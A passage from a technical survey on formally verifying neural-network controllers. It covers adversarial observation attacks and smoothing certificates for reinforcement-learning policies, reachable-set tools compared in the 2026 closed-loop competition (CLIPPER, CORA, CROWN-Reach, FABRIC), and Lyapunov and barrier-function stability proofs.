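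Oikarinen and colleagues also wanted a measure of robustness over a whole run that did not depend on any particular attack. Computing the exact worst case would require following every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause, and two possible actions at each of 50 steps already give about 10¹⁵ sequences. Their greedy version follows only one sequence, taking at each step the lowest-valued action that the bounds allow. The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the action that looks worst at one step may not lead to the lowest total reward.

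### Attacks that plan ahead

Later attacks were much stronger because they accounted for effects beyond the current step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A policy trained with the continuous version of the penalty had a reward of about 3,700 without an attack. An attack that changes each action as much as possible reduced this to about 2,650. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the reward over the whole run reduced it to about 1,080, and the paper's own attack reduced it to about 860. The paper's attack also reduced an unprotected policy's reward from about 3,170 to 160, so the penalty did help, but the results under the first attack greatly overstated its benefit.

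### Smoothing a policy

Randomised smoothing can also certify controllers. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes CROP, a framework from 2022 that certifies single decisions by comparing the two best actions. Rescale the predicted values to lie between 0 and 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best action when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the observation. No change in the observation with a Euclidean length below

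R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can then change the action. A change of length d lowers Φ⁻¹(q₁) by at most d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(q₂) by at most d/σ, so the two cannot meet before d = R. With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.03.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved in 2021 that smoothing can also cover a whole run. Suppose that, with noise on every observation, the total reward reaches some threshold with probability p. If B is the Euclidean length of all the attacker's changes in the run taken together, the probability under attack is at least

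Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof had to allow for an attacker who watches the run and adapts each change to what has happened so far. B grows with the length of the run, which weakens the guarantee. For example, with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, if the attacker can change each of 200 observations by 0.05, then B = 0.05·√200 ≈ 0.71, and the guaranteed probability falls from 99% to 11%.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also covers whole runs. It gives lower bounds on the exponential utility of the total reward, a measure that can give bad outcomes extra weight. Training a policy to avoid risk generally improved these bounds, especially against stronger attacks, but too much risk aversion made them worse.

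### Observation error in reachable sets

Reachable sets give deterministic guarantees over whole runs, provided that the errors stay within their bounds. In Reach-LP, Everett and colleagues account for observation error by changing each step in two ways. They use CROWN to bound the controller over a wider set, which contains every observation possible from the current states. They then add a term for the worst-case error to the limit on each face of the next set.

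Recall that Reach-LP bounds a·x⁺ by replacing the control with a linear function Gx + g. If the controller sees x + e instead of x, the bound becomes

a·x⁺ ≤ a(A + BG)x + aBg + aBGe.

If each error eᵢ is at most ēᵢ in size, the last term is at most Σᵢ ēᵢ|(aBG)ᵢ|.

In the double-integrator example, the upper line for the control was −0.4x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. If both measurements can be off by up to 0.1, and the same line remains valid over the wider set of measurements, the limit on the next velocity rises by 0.1·(0.4 + 1) = 0.14, from 0.5 to 0.64. The limit on the position rises by half as much, from 1.35 to 1.42.

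The term returns at every step, so the reachable set no longer shrinks to a point. Take the two-neuron controller that halves the state, and let it observe x with an error of up to ē. The true radius r becomes r/2 + ē/2 after one step and settles at ē. With the relaxation from the earlier example, whose lower lines have slope α, the computed radius becomes

(1 − α/2)r + (1 + α)ē/2.

No single slope α is best for both the factor on r and the error term. With α = 1, the factor is exact but the error term is twice its exact value, and the radius settles at 2ē. With α = 0, the error term is exact, but the radius grows by ē/2 at every step.

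### Hamilton–Jacobi verification

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid passing sets from step to step. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, computes a number V(x, t) for every point on a grid of states. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure, negative for states that have already failed. V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system can reach between time t and the end, if the observation errors are as harmful as possible. At the end V equals l, and the solver works backwards in small time steps Δ:

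V(x, t) ≈ the smaller of l(x) and the minimum over e of V(x + Δ·f(x, π(x + e)), t + Δ).

Here f gives the rate of change of the state. As Δ shrinks, this rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which existing software can solve. If V is positive at the starting state, no sequence of errors within the bounds leads to failure at any point in the run.

For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounds the controls that observation errors around each grid point can cause, and the solver assumes the worst control within those bounds. Bounding the control separately from the plant loses much less precision here than in reachable-set computation, because each calculation covers a single state and the bounds reflect little besides the observation error.

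The first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second that must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues proved the starting state safe as long as the network's errors stay within bounds that contain up to 99.68% of the errors on test images. The proof does not cover a run in which even one error exceeds the bounds. When the bounds were widened to contain 99.7%, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but the method found other settings that were.

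In the second test, a rover drives among obstacles in the dark, and its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its lights. The controller is a network that imitates a planner. Bounding the network at 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for V took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues also simulated the original planner with random errors, using 10,000 runs from each grid state, but the simulations missed many unsafe states that the solver found. They used V to calculate how long the rover can safely drive before it needs its lights.

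On a rover with one obstacle, they also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a tool that passes sets of states from one time step to the next. The table gives the volume, in square metres times radians, of the states that each method could not prove safe.

| Time covered | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

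The ratio grows because NNV encloses its set in a new box at every step, and the excess from these boxes accumulates. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a GPU, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores.

The solver approximates V between grid points, which introduces a numerical error that bound propagation does not have. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The rover has only three, but a quadrotor with twelve would need 10²⁴ points for each moment in time, at 100 points per variable.

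## From 2019: nonlinear plants and long horizons

A quadrotor has twelve state variables, too many to cover with a grid of states, so verifiers for such systems pass whole sets of states from one step to the next. Reach-LP and Reach-SDP did this for linear plants over short runs. Most tasks in the closed-loop competition run for 10 to 50 steps, and many of the plants have sines and products in their equations. For these plants, the verifier must relax both the plant and the controller, and each relaxation adds some error at every step. Errors can also build up when each step is computed exactly, because many verifiers store the result of a step as a box.

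### How a turning set outgrows its box

Suppose a plant only rotates its state (x, y) about the origin, by 45 degrees per step, and both coordinates start between −1 and 1. After one step the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it reaches √2 in each direction. If the verifier keeps only this box, the next step enlarges it by a factor of √2 again. This repeated enlargement is called the wrapping effect, and after eight steps it makes the computed box 16 times too wide, although the true square is back where it started.

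Each step of θ degrees, with θ between 0 and 90, multiplies the box's width by cos θ + sin θ. Over a full turn, smaller steps widen the box more. At 10 degrees per step, the box is about 200 times too wide after the full 36 steps. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

A controller that draws the states together may not make up for this. If the loop also shrinks the set by 10% at every 10-degree step, the true set shrinks to about 2% of its original width over a full turn, while the computed box becomes 4.5 times as wide. Such rotations are common in physical systems. A swinging pendulum, for example, traces a closed curve in the plane of angle and speed.

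Zonotopes avoid the problem for linear motion, because a rotation only changes the coefficients of their noise symbols. But every nonlinear operation adds new symbols. After many steps, a tool has to merge some of them to keep the expressions short, usually by putting a box around part of the set.

### Restarting from a box or substituting back

A box also loses the connection between one step and the next. Take an object with position p and velocity v whose controller reverses the velocity at every step:

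p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = −v.

The first step adds v to p and the second subtracts it, so every position returns to its starting value after two steps. If p and v both start between −1 and 1, a verifier that restarts from a box after each step bounds p between −2 and 2 after one step and between −3 and 3 after two. The second bound is loose because the box allows any p to be paired with any v. Substituting the first step into the second gives p + v − v = p, which is exact.

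Restarting from the exact set of reachable states would add no error, because the next state depends only on the current one. All the error from using a box instead comes from pairs of p and v that the box contains but the system never reaches.

Researchers call a calculation concrete if it restarts from a box at every step, and symbolic if it substitutes back to the starting state. A symbolic calculation treats the whole run as one very deep network, with a copy of the controller and the plant for each time step. A backward pass then bounds the final state by linear functions of the starting state, as CROWN bounds a classifier's scores by linear functions of the image.

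Long runs make this difficult. A relaxation at step 30 depends on the range of states at step 30, which normally comes from a concrete calculation. The error of a straight line around a smooth curve grows roughly with the square of the range, so a box ten times too wide makes the relaxation about 100 times looser. A symbolic bound can therefore fail because the boxes it relies on have grown too wide.

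Substituting back can even lose information that a box would keep. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives ReLU(x) a lower bound of 0, while a lower line with slope 1, substituted back to x, gives −1. In one experiment, Akinwande and colleagues therefore compute both bounds at every step and keep the tighter one. Substituting back to the start also takes more computation. Bounding the state at each of 50 steps this way requires 1,275 passes through a copy of the loop instead of 50.

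A common compromise is to substitute back over several steps and then restart. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) divide 47 steps of a simple car model into four stretches of ten steps and one of seven.

### Polynomials for the plant and the controller

Tools for nonlinear plants without neural networks already used Taylor models to keep the link to the starting state. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval, called the remainder, that contains the error. Polynomials of higher degree can follow curves more closely than lines can. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the polynomial x − x³/6 is within 0.0003 of sin x, while the best straight line is off by up to 0.005.

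The problem was how to connect a network to a Taylor model. Reducing the controller to a range of outputs would break the link between state and control again. Researchers found several ways to describe the network by polynomials as well:

- **Sherlock**, in the version that Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan published in 2019, runs the network on sample states, fits a polynomial to the outputs, and then bounds the largest difference between the polynomial and the network over the current set.
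- **Verisig**, which Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns the network into differential equations. The derivative of the sigmoid σ is σ(1 − σ), so σ(z) is the value at time 1 of the solution of g′ = z·g(1 − g) that starts from g = ½. A tool for plants can then process the network as if it were more plant. Tanh allows the same trick, but ReLU does not.
- **POLAR**, which Huang, Fan and colleagues published in 2022, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It replaces each σ by a polynomial of low degree, inserts the neuron's Taylor model, and moves the terms of high degree into the remainder. Otherwise three layers of cubic polynomials would already give degree 27.

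CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow powers and products of the noise symbols as well as the linear terms of an ordinary zonotope. For example, a polynomial zonotope with x = ε and y = ε² represents a piece of a parabola exactly, while any ordinary zonotope around the same curve also contains points above it. CORA computes such a set for each layer of the network in turn and can refine its approximation of individual neurons if the result is too loose.

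The weakness of polynomials is their size. A cubic polynomial in twelve variables has 455 coefficients, while a linear function has 13.

### CROWN inside a model of the plant

Other tools keep CROWN for the controller but combine it with a separate method for the plant. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, originally tracked only a box, by calculating how each side moves. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes the method. For a system with n state variables, the box has n lower limits and n upper limits, and these 2n numbers have their own equations of motion. Simulating this larger system once gives a valid box for every moment.

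A trajectory can leave the box only through one of its faces. The upper limit on a variable therefore needs to rise only as fast as the variable can rise on the upper face. Suppose x changes at the rate u, the controller sets u = −x, and x lies between −r and r. Over the whole box, u can be as high as r. A verifier that uses this bound lets the box grow at the rate r, so its radius increases 2.7-fold in one second. On the upper face, however, x equals r, so u is −r and the limit falls. With bounds taken on the faces, the radius shrinks to 0.37 of its original value after one second, which matches the true reachable set.

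Jafarpour and colleagues offer three versions of the calculation. The fastest uses one range of controls for the whole box. A tighter version computes CROWN's linear bounds for the whole box but evaluates them on each face, and the slowest runs CROWN separately on each of the 2n faces. For ReLU networks, they prove that each version is at least as tight as the faster ones. For linear plants, they add a variant that combines the coefficients of the plant and controller. With small enough time steps, this variant gives the same sets as Reach-LP.

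An axis-aligned box is still subject to wrapping. If the plant only rotates, this method inflates the box by the full factor of 535 per turn. immrax now also has an algorithm for polytopes. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it linearises the system around a central trajectory and bounds the rest with CROWN.

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, symbolically combines CROWN's linear bounds on the control with Taylor models of the plant. This preserves the control's dependence on the state, as in Reach-LP. If the resulting set is too large, CROWN-Reach divides the starting set into cells and processes them in parallel. It computes the controller's bounds on a GPU and the Taylor models on CPU cores.

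### Piecewise-linear plants and integer programs

OVERT, which Sidrane and colleagues published in 2022, instead converts the plant into a form an exact network verifier can handle. It encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear bounds. Integer variables select the linear piece, much as they select the branch of a ReLU in the encoding by Tjeng and colleagues. One integer program then contains both the plant and the controller, and a solver finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable after one or more steps.

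OvertPoly extends this to functions of several variables. It lays a grid over the variables, stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point, and interpolates between them. A term such as speed times the cosine of the heading then needs only one enclosure.

These programs are precise but slow, and they treat the controller exactly only if its neurons are piecewise linear. Akinwande and colleagues tested OVERT's verifier and OvertPoly on twelve competition tasks, and each could handle four. Of the other eight, seven had sigmoid or tanh neurons, and one, an airplane with twelve state variables and six controls, produced too large a program.

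### The 2026 closed-loop competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle, a simple model of a car | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
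| Attitude control of a rigid body | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

No design is best on every problem. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 cells and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the same property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain directions. But for the double-pendulum controller with looser limits, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach completed the proof with 225 cells and JuliaReach with 72. All three found a violation for the controller that has to satisfy tighter limits.

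Spacecraft docking stayed unsolved for another year, although its plant is linear and its controller is small. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear requirement that speed not exceed 0.2 plus a small multiple of the distance to the other spacecraft. The fastest permitted start, at the closest permitted distance, is also less than 2% below this limit, so even a slightly oversized set crosses it. JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

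Another hard task is balancing a pole on a cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and the state has to stay within 0.001 of its target for the last two seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove anything about this task, and it did so after its developers reduced the starting set to 40% of its size in each direction.

The controllers are small compared with the networks that verifiers handle in isolation. None has more than about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs or 6 outputs. They are hard to verify because the network runs repeatedly, with a nonlinear plant between runs. Progress since 2025 was slow. The returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same tasks, and the most notable change was that JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

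### CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER in September 2026. It brings the plant into the machinery of α,β-CROWN, including branch and bound. It works as follows:

1. It encloses each nonlinear term of the plant on a grid, as OvertPoly does, and computes one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound from the grid values.
2. It inserts these bounds into a computation graph next to the controller and chains together one copy of the graph per time step. The inputs of the whole graph are the starting state and the disturbances at every step.
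3. It passes boxes through the steps. If the boxes prove the property, it stops.
4. If the check fails at some step, it runs a backward pass from that step to the starting state. The relaxations in this pass use the ranges from the boxes.
5. If a bound is still too loose, it splits the range of a state variable, at the start or at any later step, or the range of a neuron's input, as β-CROWN does. It then bounds both parts again.

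To see how the grid becomes two lines, suppose a plant contains the term x², with x between −1 and 1 and grid points at −1, 0 and 1. Joining upper values of 1, 0 and 1 with straight lines gives |x|, which is never below x². Joining lower values of 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75 gives |x| − 0.25, which is never above x². For a single upper line, CLIPPER picks a slope and raises the line until it is at or above all three upper values. Checking these points is enough because the enclosure is straight between them. CLIPPER then uses gradient steps to search for the best slope, as α-CROWN does.

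With slope 0, the lines here are 1 and −0.25, which are 1.25 apart. After a split at x = 0, slope 1 fits the right half, and the lines x and x − 0.25 are only 0.25 apart.

Earlier verifiers for networks in isolation split the input or the neurons, and had no equivalent of splitting the state in the middle of a run. Suppose a car's heading at step 20 could be anything between 0 and 90 degrees. Splitting this range at 45 degrees groups the trajectories by their heading at step 20 instead of by where they started, and it narrows the range of every sine and cosine that depends on this heading. CLIPPER then has to recompute the boxes for all later steps, separately for each half, because the new relaxations hold only for trajectories that pass through that half. The property is proved if both halves pass the check.

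CLIPPER computes how strongly the final bound depends on each state variable and each neuron, and splits the one with the largest value. On all the competition tasks, this rule picked only state variables. The controllers contribute little of the error in these tasks. For example, only seven of the 500 ReLUs in the unicycle's network were unstable in the first pass through all the steps.

Akinwande and colleagues also measured what the new parts contribute. With the same limit on total splits, splitting intermediate states made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control than splitting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer. On the unicycle, relaxing each plant term as a whole was faster but looser than breaking it into a cosine and a product and relaxing these with CROWN's own rules. After 15 steps, it had taken 12 seconds instead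 of 88 but gave a set with more than three times the volume.

### How CLIPPER compares

The main test used twelve tasks from the 2025 competition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion of each plant with discrete steps. Simulations showed that four of the twelve properties fail in this version, although three of those four hold in continuous time. For these tasks, a tool counted as successful if it could compute the reachable sets.

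CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve tasks. It certified six of the eight properties that hold and computed sets for the four that fail. CORA handled eight tasks, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach, OVERT's verifier and OvertPoly four each. No other tool handled a task that CLIPPER could not. The table gives the results for the eight properties that hold.

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
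|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 30 | 865 s and 106 s | 265 s and 7.4 s | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |
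| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |

CLIPPER took 3 to 14 times as long as CORA on the unicycle and both navigation tasks. In all three, a vehicle changes its heading, which rotates the set of possible positions. CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box, while CORA's zonotopes can turn with the motion. Akinwande and colleagues name wrapping as the likely reason CLIPPER was slower, since it compensates for wrapping with more splits, which take time. CORA computed the smallest final set on six tasks, and CLIPPER on two.

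The comparison with the older integer-programming tools is the most convincing part of these results. Those tools work in discrete time and ran with their default solver settings, and CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster on every task they support. The comparison with CROWN-Reach is much weaker evidence. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to replace the part that integrates the plant's continuous motion. CORA and immrax needed no such change, although CORA ran the cruise-control task with a less precise setting because the competition setting made it crash.

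In the competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the quadrotor property in continuous time but were inconclusive on the discrete version. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA failed on attitude control because its sets take more computation as the number of state variables and neurons grows. But CORA proved the attitude-control property in five seconds in the competition, so size alone cannot explain the failure.

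A further test used a much larger controller, which brakes a car based on camera images. A second network generates the images from the distance to the obstacle. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and analysed the loop with α,β-CROWN. They could unroll it over at most three steps, and 3,868 cells remained undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of those follow from a short calculation of how far the car can roll if the controller never brakes, and bounds on the network settled only the other eleven.

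### Meeting in the middle

Errors grow with the number of steps, so it can help to compute some steps forward from the start and the rest backward from the goal or the unsafe set. Ruling out a collision requires an outer backward set, which contains every state from which the system may reach the unsafe set. To prove arrival, the verifier instead needs an inner set, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal. Everett and colleagues computed such an inner set for linear plants.

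FABRIC computes both for nonlinear plants. For the outer set, it encodes the plant and the controller as an integer program, requires the next state to lie in the target, and finds the lowest and highest values of each current state variable. At first the program covers the system's whole operating region, so its enclosures are loose. FABRIC therefore uses the resulting box as the new region and repeats the calculation. On an attitude-control task, this reduced the volume of the set by a factor of about 200.

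For the inner set, FABRIC samples states from the outer set and keeps those that reach the target. It takes the largest box that fits inside their convex hull as a candidate, then tries to prove with an ordinary forward calculation that every state in the box reaches the target. FABRIC proves that the system reaches the goal if the set computed forward from the start fits inside the inner set computed backward from the goal.

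Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on controllers they trained themselves. For the largest unicycle controller, FABRIC computed 47 steps forward and three backward, taking 385 seconds to prove arrival and 409 seconds to prove safety. The forward method alone took 2,928 seconds for both. FABRIC was slower on the cart with the rotating weight, which the forward method handles in two or three seconds. On attitude control, FABRIC's two proofs together took up to twice as long as the forward method.

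*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) makes the backward calculation easier by changing the network. The neurons apply polynomials in Bernstein form, a way of writing a polynomial on an interval so that its smallest and largest coefficients bound its values there. A verifier can therefore bound each polynomial without searching for its extremes. BernBRS splits the set of inputs, or the ranges of selected neurons, and sorts the pieces into those that certainly reach the target, those that cannot, and those still undecided.

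They applied it to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The robot fell in 8 of 50 test runs, and they analysed five of the falls. They merged the controller with a linearised model of the robot for up to 20 control steps (one second), giving a network with 40 layers. BernBRS then computed states from which a fall was certain and states from which it was impossible. These proofs hold for the linearised model, but the simulated robot can behave differently, for instance when a foot touches the ground.

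## From 2021: proofs of stability and controllers trained to be provable

A reachable-set proof covers only a fixed number of steps, so it can show that a drone stays safe for five seconds, but not afterwards. To cover unlimited time, a verifier can look for a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles at its target. Control theorists have used such quantities since Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced them in 1892.

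### One inequality for all time

Let g(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the next state of the closed loop, and let x* be the target, a state in which the controller holds the system still. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much like an energy, with

V(x*) = 0, and both V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other x.

In practice, as Li and colleagues describe, a verifier checks a slightly stronger form of the last condition:

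V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a small positive constant. After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 0.6% of that value in 50 steps and keeps shrinking towards zero, a value that V has only at the target.

This inequality covers all future time but involves only a single step, so the verifier doesn't pass sets from one step to the next and its errors cannot compound. However, the inequality has to hold over a whole operating region instead of a small set of starting states, and someone has to find a suitable V.

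### A region that trajectories cannot leave

Motors have limited torque, so V usually decreases only in some region around the target. Proving the inequality for every state in a box is not enough, because the system can leave the box while V is still falling. Take V = x² + 9y² and the box where x and y lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 0.9) to (2, 0) lowers V from 7.29 to 4, but the new state is outside the box, where V may rise again.

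The proof therefore uses a sublevel set, which contains all states with V below some number ρ. In the example, the set with V < 1 lies inside the box, because x stays between −1 and 1 and y between −1/3 and 1/3. From any state in this set, the next state has a lower V, so it is in the set too. The system never leaves the set, and the inequality applies at every future step. The sublevel set is thus a proven part of the system's region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the system settles at its target.

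Earlier methods proved the inequality over the whole box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, point out that this demands a decrease in the corners of the box, where it contributes nothing to the result. They check a weaker condition for every x in the box:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

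The certified region is then the part of the sublevel set inside the box, and it can reach the box's edges. In the paper's example, the loop shrinks both coordinates by 10% per step, the box is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and V is the squared distance from the origin. The new method certifies the whole square, of area 4, while the old one certifies only a disc of area 3.14.

### Why the target is the hardest place

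At the target both sides of the inequality are zero, which leaves no margin for the error of a relaxation. For example, if the controller halves the state and V(x) = x², the verifier has to show that x² − (x/2)² is positive. Suppose it bounds x² from below by a tangent at the middle of an interval, and (x/2)² from above by a chord. On an interval from l to 2l, with l positive, this gives a lower bound of 0.5l², so the proof succeeds. Ten such intervals cover everything from 1 down to about 0.001, but no finite number reaches zero. An interval that contains zero cannot have a positive lower bound, because x² − (x/2)² is zero there.

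Each halving of the distance requires more small cubes in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, twelve small squares fill the space between a square and another half as wide inside it. In six dimensions, the same step takes 4,032 small cubes.

One way out is to allow a small tolerance ε:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ε.

Applying this repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about ε/κ, if ε/κ is below ρ. An example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses κ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, which gives 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance from the target, the system ends up within about 0.003 of the target and stays there, but the proof does not show that it converges to the target. Without κ, the tolerance would invalidate the proof, because V could rise by 10⁻⁶ at every step.

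The same calculation applies to disturbances such as wind. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, the state stays in the sublevel set as long as ν/κ is no larger than ρ.

The other way out is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, where V is below some number c₁. Li and colleagues do this for systems in continuous time, where the condition concerns the rate at which V changes:

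∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x).

To bound the gradient ∇V, α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the chain rule to the computation graph. A second check verifies that the motion does not point out of the box anywhere on its surface where V ≤ c₂. Together the two checks prove that every trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. The system may circle the target forever inside this small set.

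### Barrier functions

Safety requires less than stability, since the system only has to stay out of trouble. A barrier function h is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

with a positive constant α. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so it cannot fall any further. Inside the set h may fall, but only ever more slowly as it nears zero, and it stays above h(0)·e^(−αt). A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, although it may never reach its target either.

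Here the safe set is itself the region that trajectories cannot leave. The verifier checks that every state in a box around the set either has a negative h or satisfies the inequality. The inequality is hardest to prove at points on the set's edge where the system moves almost parallel to that edge, because h barely changes there.

A tolerance is more dangerous for a barrier function than for a Lyapunov function. If the verifier lets the barrier function h change at a rate as low as −αh − ε, then h can fall to −ε/α, which is outside the safe set. The verifier then also has to check the states where h is between −ε/α and 0, and the designer has to place the boundary of the safe set far enough from the real hazard that these states avoid it too.

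A control barrier function only requires that, at every state in the safe set, some permitted control satisfies the inequality. If the plant's motion depends linearly on the control, the best choice is always at a corner of the set of permitted controls, so the verifier only needs to compare the corners.

### Limits on slopes

In 2021 Yin, Seiler and Arcak combined interval bounds with a semidefinite test of stability. A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Let

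x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5·tanh(x).

Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. With s = tanh(x)/x, the closed loop is x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.5s)x. Over all x, s can be anything between 0 and 1, so the factor can come arbitrarily close to 1.2, and the test fails. If x stays between −2 and 2, however, s is at least 0.48. The factor then lies between 0.70 and 0.96, and V(x) = x² falls by at least 8% per step. The restriction to a region is necessary because the controller is too weak when |x| exceeds about 2.46, and the state then grows without bound.

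In a larger network, interval bounds turn limits on the first layer's inputs into limits on every neuron's input, and therefore on its slope. A semidefinite program then searches for a quadratic V that decreases for every combination of slopes within these limits. The sublevel set of V, an ellipsoid, must fit inside the region where the limits hold. A larger region allows a wider range of slopes, which makes the condition on V harder to satisfy.

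The factor 0.96 applies at every distance from the target, so this proof needs no tolerance or excluded neighbourhood. But the test assumes a linear plant, apart from uncertainties that similar quadratic constraints can describe.

### From integer programs to bound propagation

Dai, Landry and colleagues used integer programs instead, also in 2021. The solver maximizes V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the states in a box. If the maximum is positive, the state that attains it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the inequality holds throughout the box. Yang and colleagues explain that the method scales better than the general logic solvers used before it, but it needs a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant, and the proof applies to that approximation.

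Yang and colleagues removed this restriction by giving the whole expression to α,β-CROWN, including the sines and products in the plant's equations. They also chose a form of V that needs no proof of positivity:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(δI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a network, R is a trained matrix and δ is a small positive number. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at the target. Likewise, they subtract the controller's output at the target, so that it always gives the right control there. α,β-CROWN bounds the condition over the box, splits the box where the bounds are too loose, and prefers to split at the target. Repeating the check with different values of ρ gives the largest region it can certify.

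In some of their systems, the controller does not receive the full state. A pendulum's controller receives only the angle, and the controller of a drone flying in a vertical plane receives distances along six lidar rays. A second network, called an observer, estimates the rest. The verifier treats the estimation error as additional state variables and proves that both the state and the error go to zero. These were the first such proofs for neural controllers with incomplete measurements.

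| System | Variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

For the fully observed pendulum and the vehicle, the certified region contained those of all the earlier methods that Yang and colleagues compared. For the pendulum with incomplete measurements, the motor's torque was limited to a third of gravity's maximum torque, which is too little to hold the pendulum still at more than about 19 degrees from upright. Earlier work had allowed 24 times as much torque. The proofs for incomplete measurements assume that only the starting state is uncertain, so they don't cover sensor noise or an attacker who alters the measurements.

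Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier, α,β-CROWN, on networks from DITL, a 2023 method based on integer programming. For a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, it took 129 seconds, compared with DITL's 448. For an aircraft model with six, it took 217 seconds, compared with 1,935. Both methods' aircraft times are for DITL's original check, which missed parts of the box. DITL was slightly faster on the pendulum because α,β-CROWN spent most of its 11 seconds starting up.

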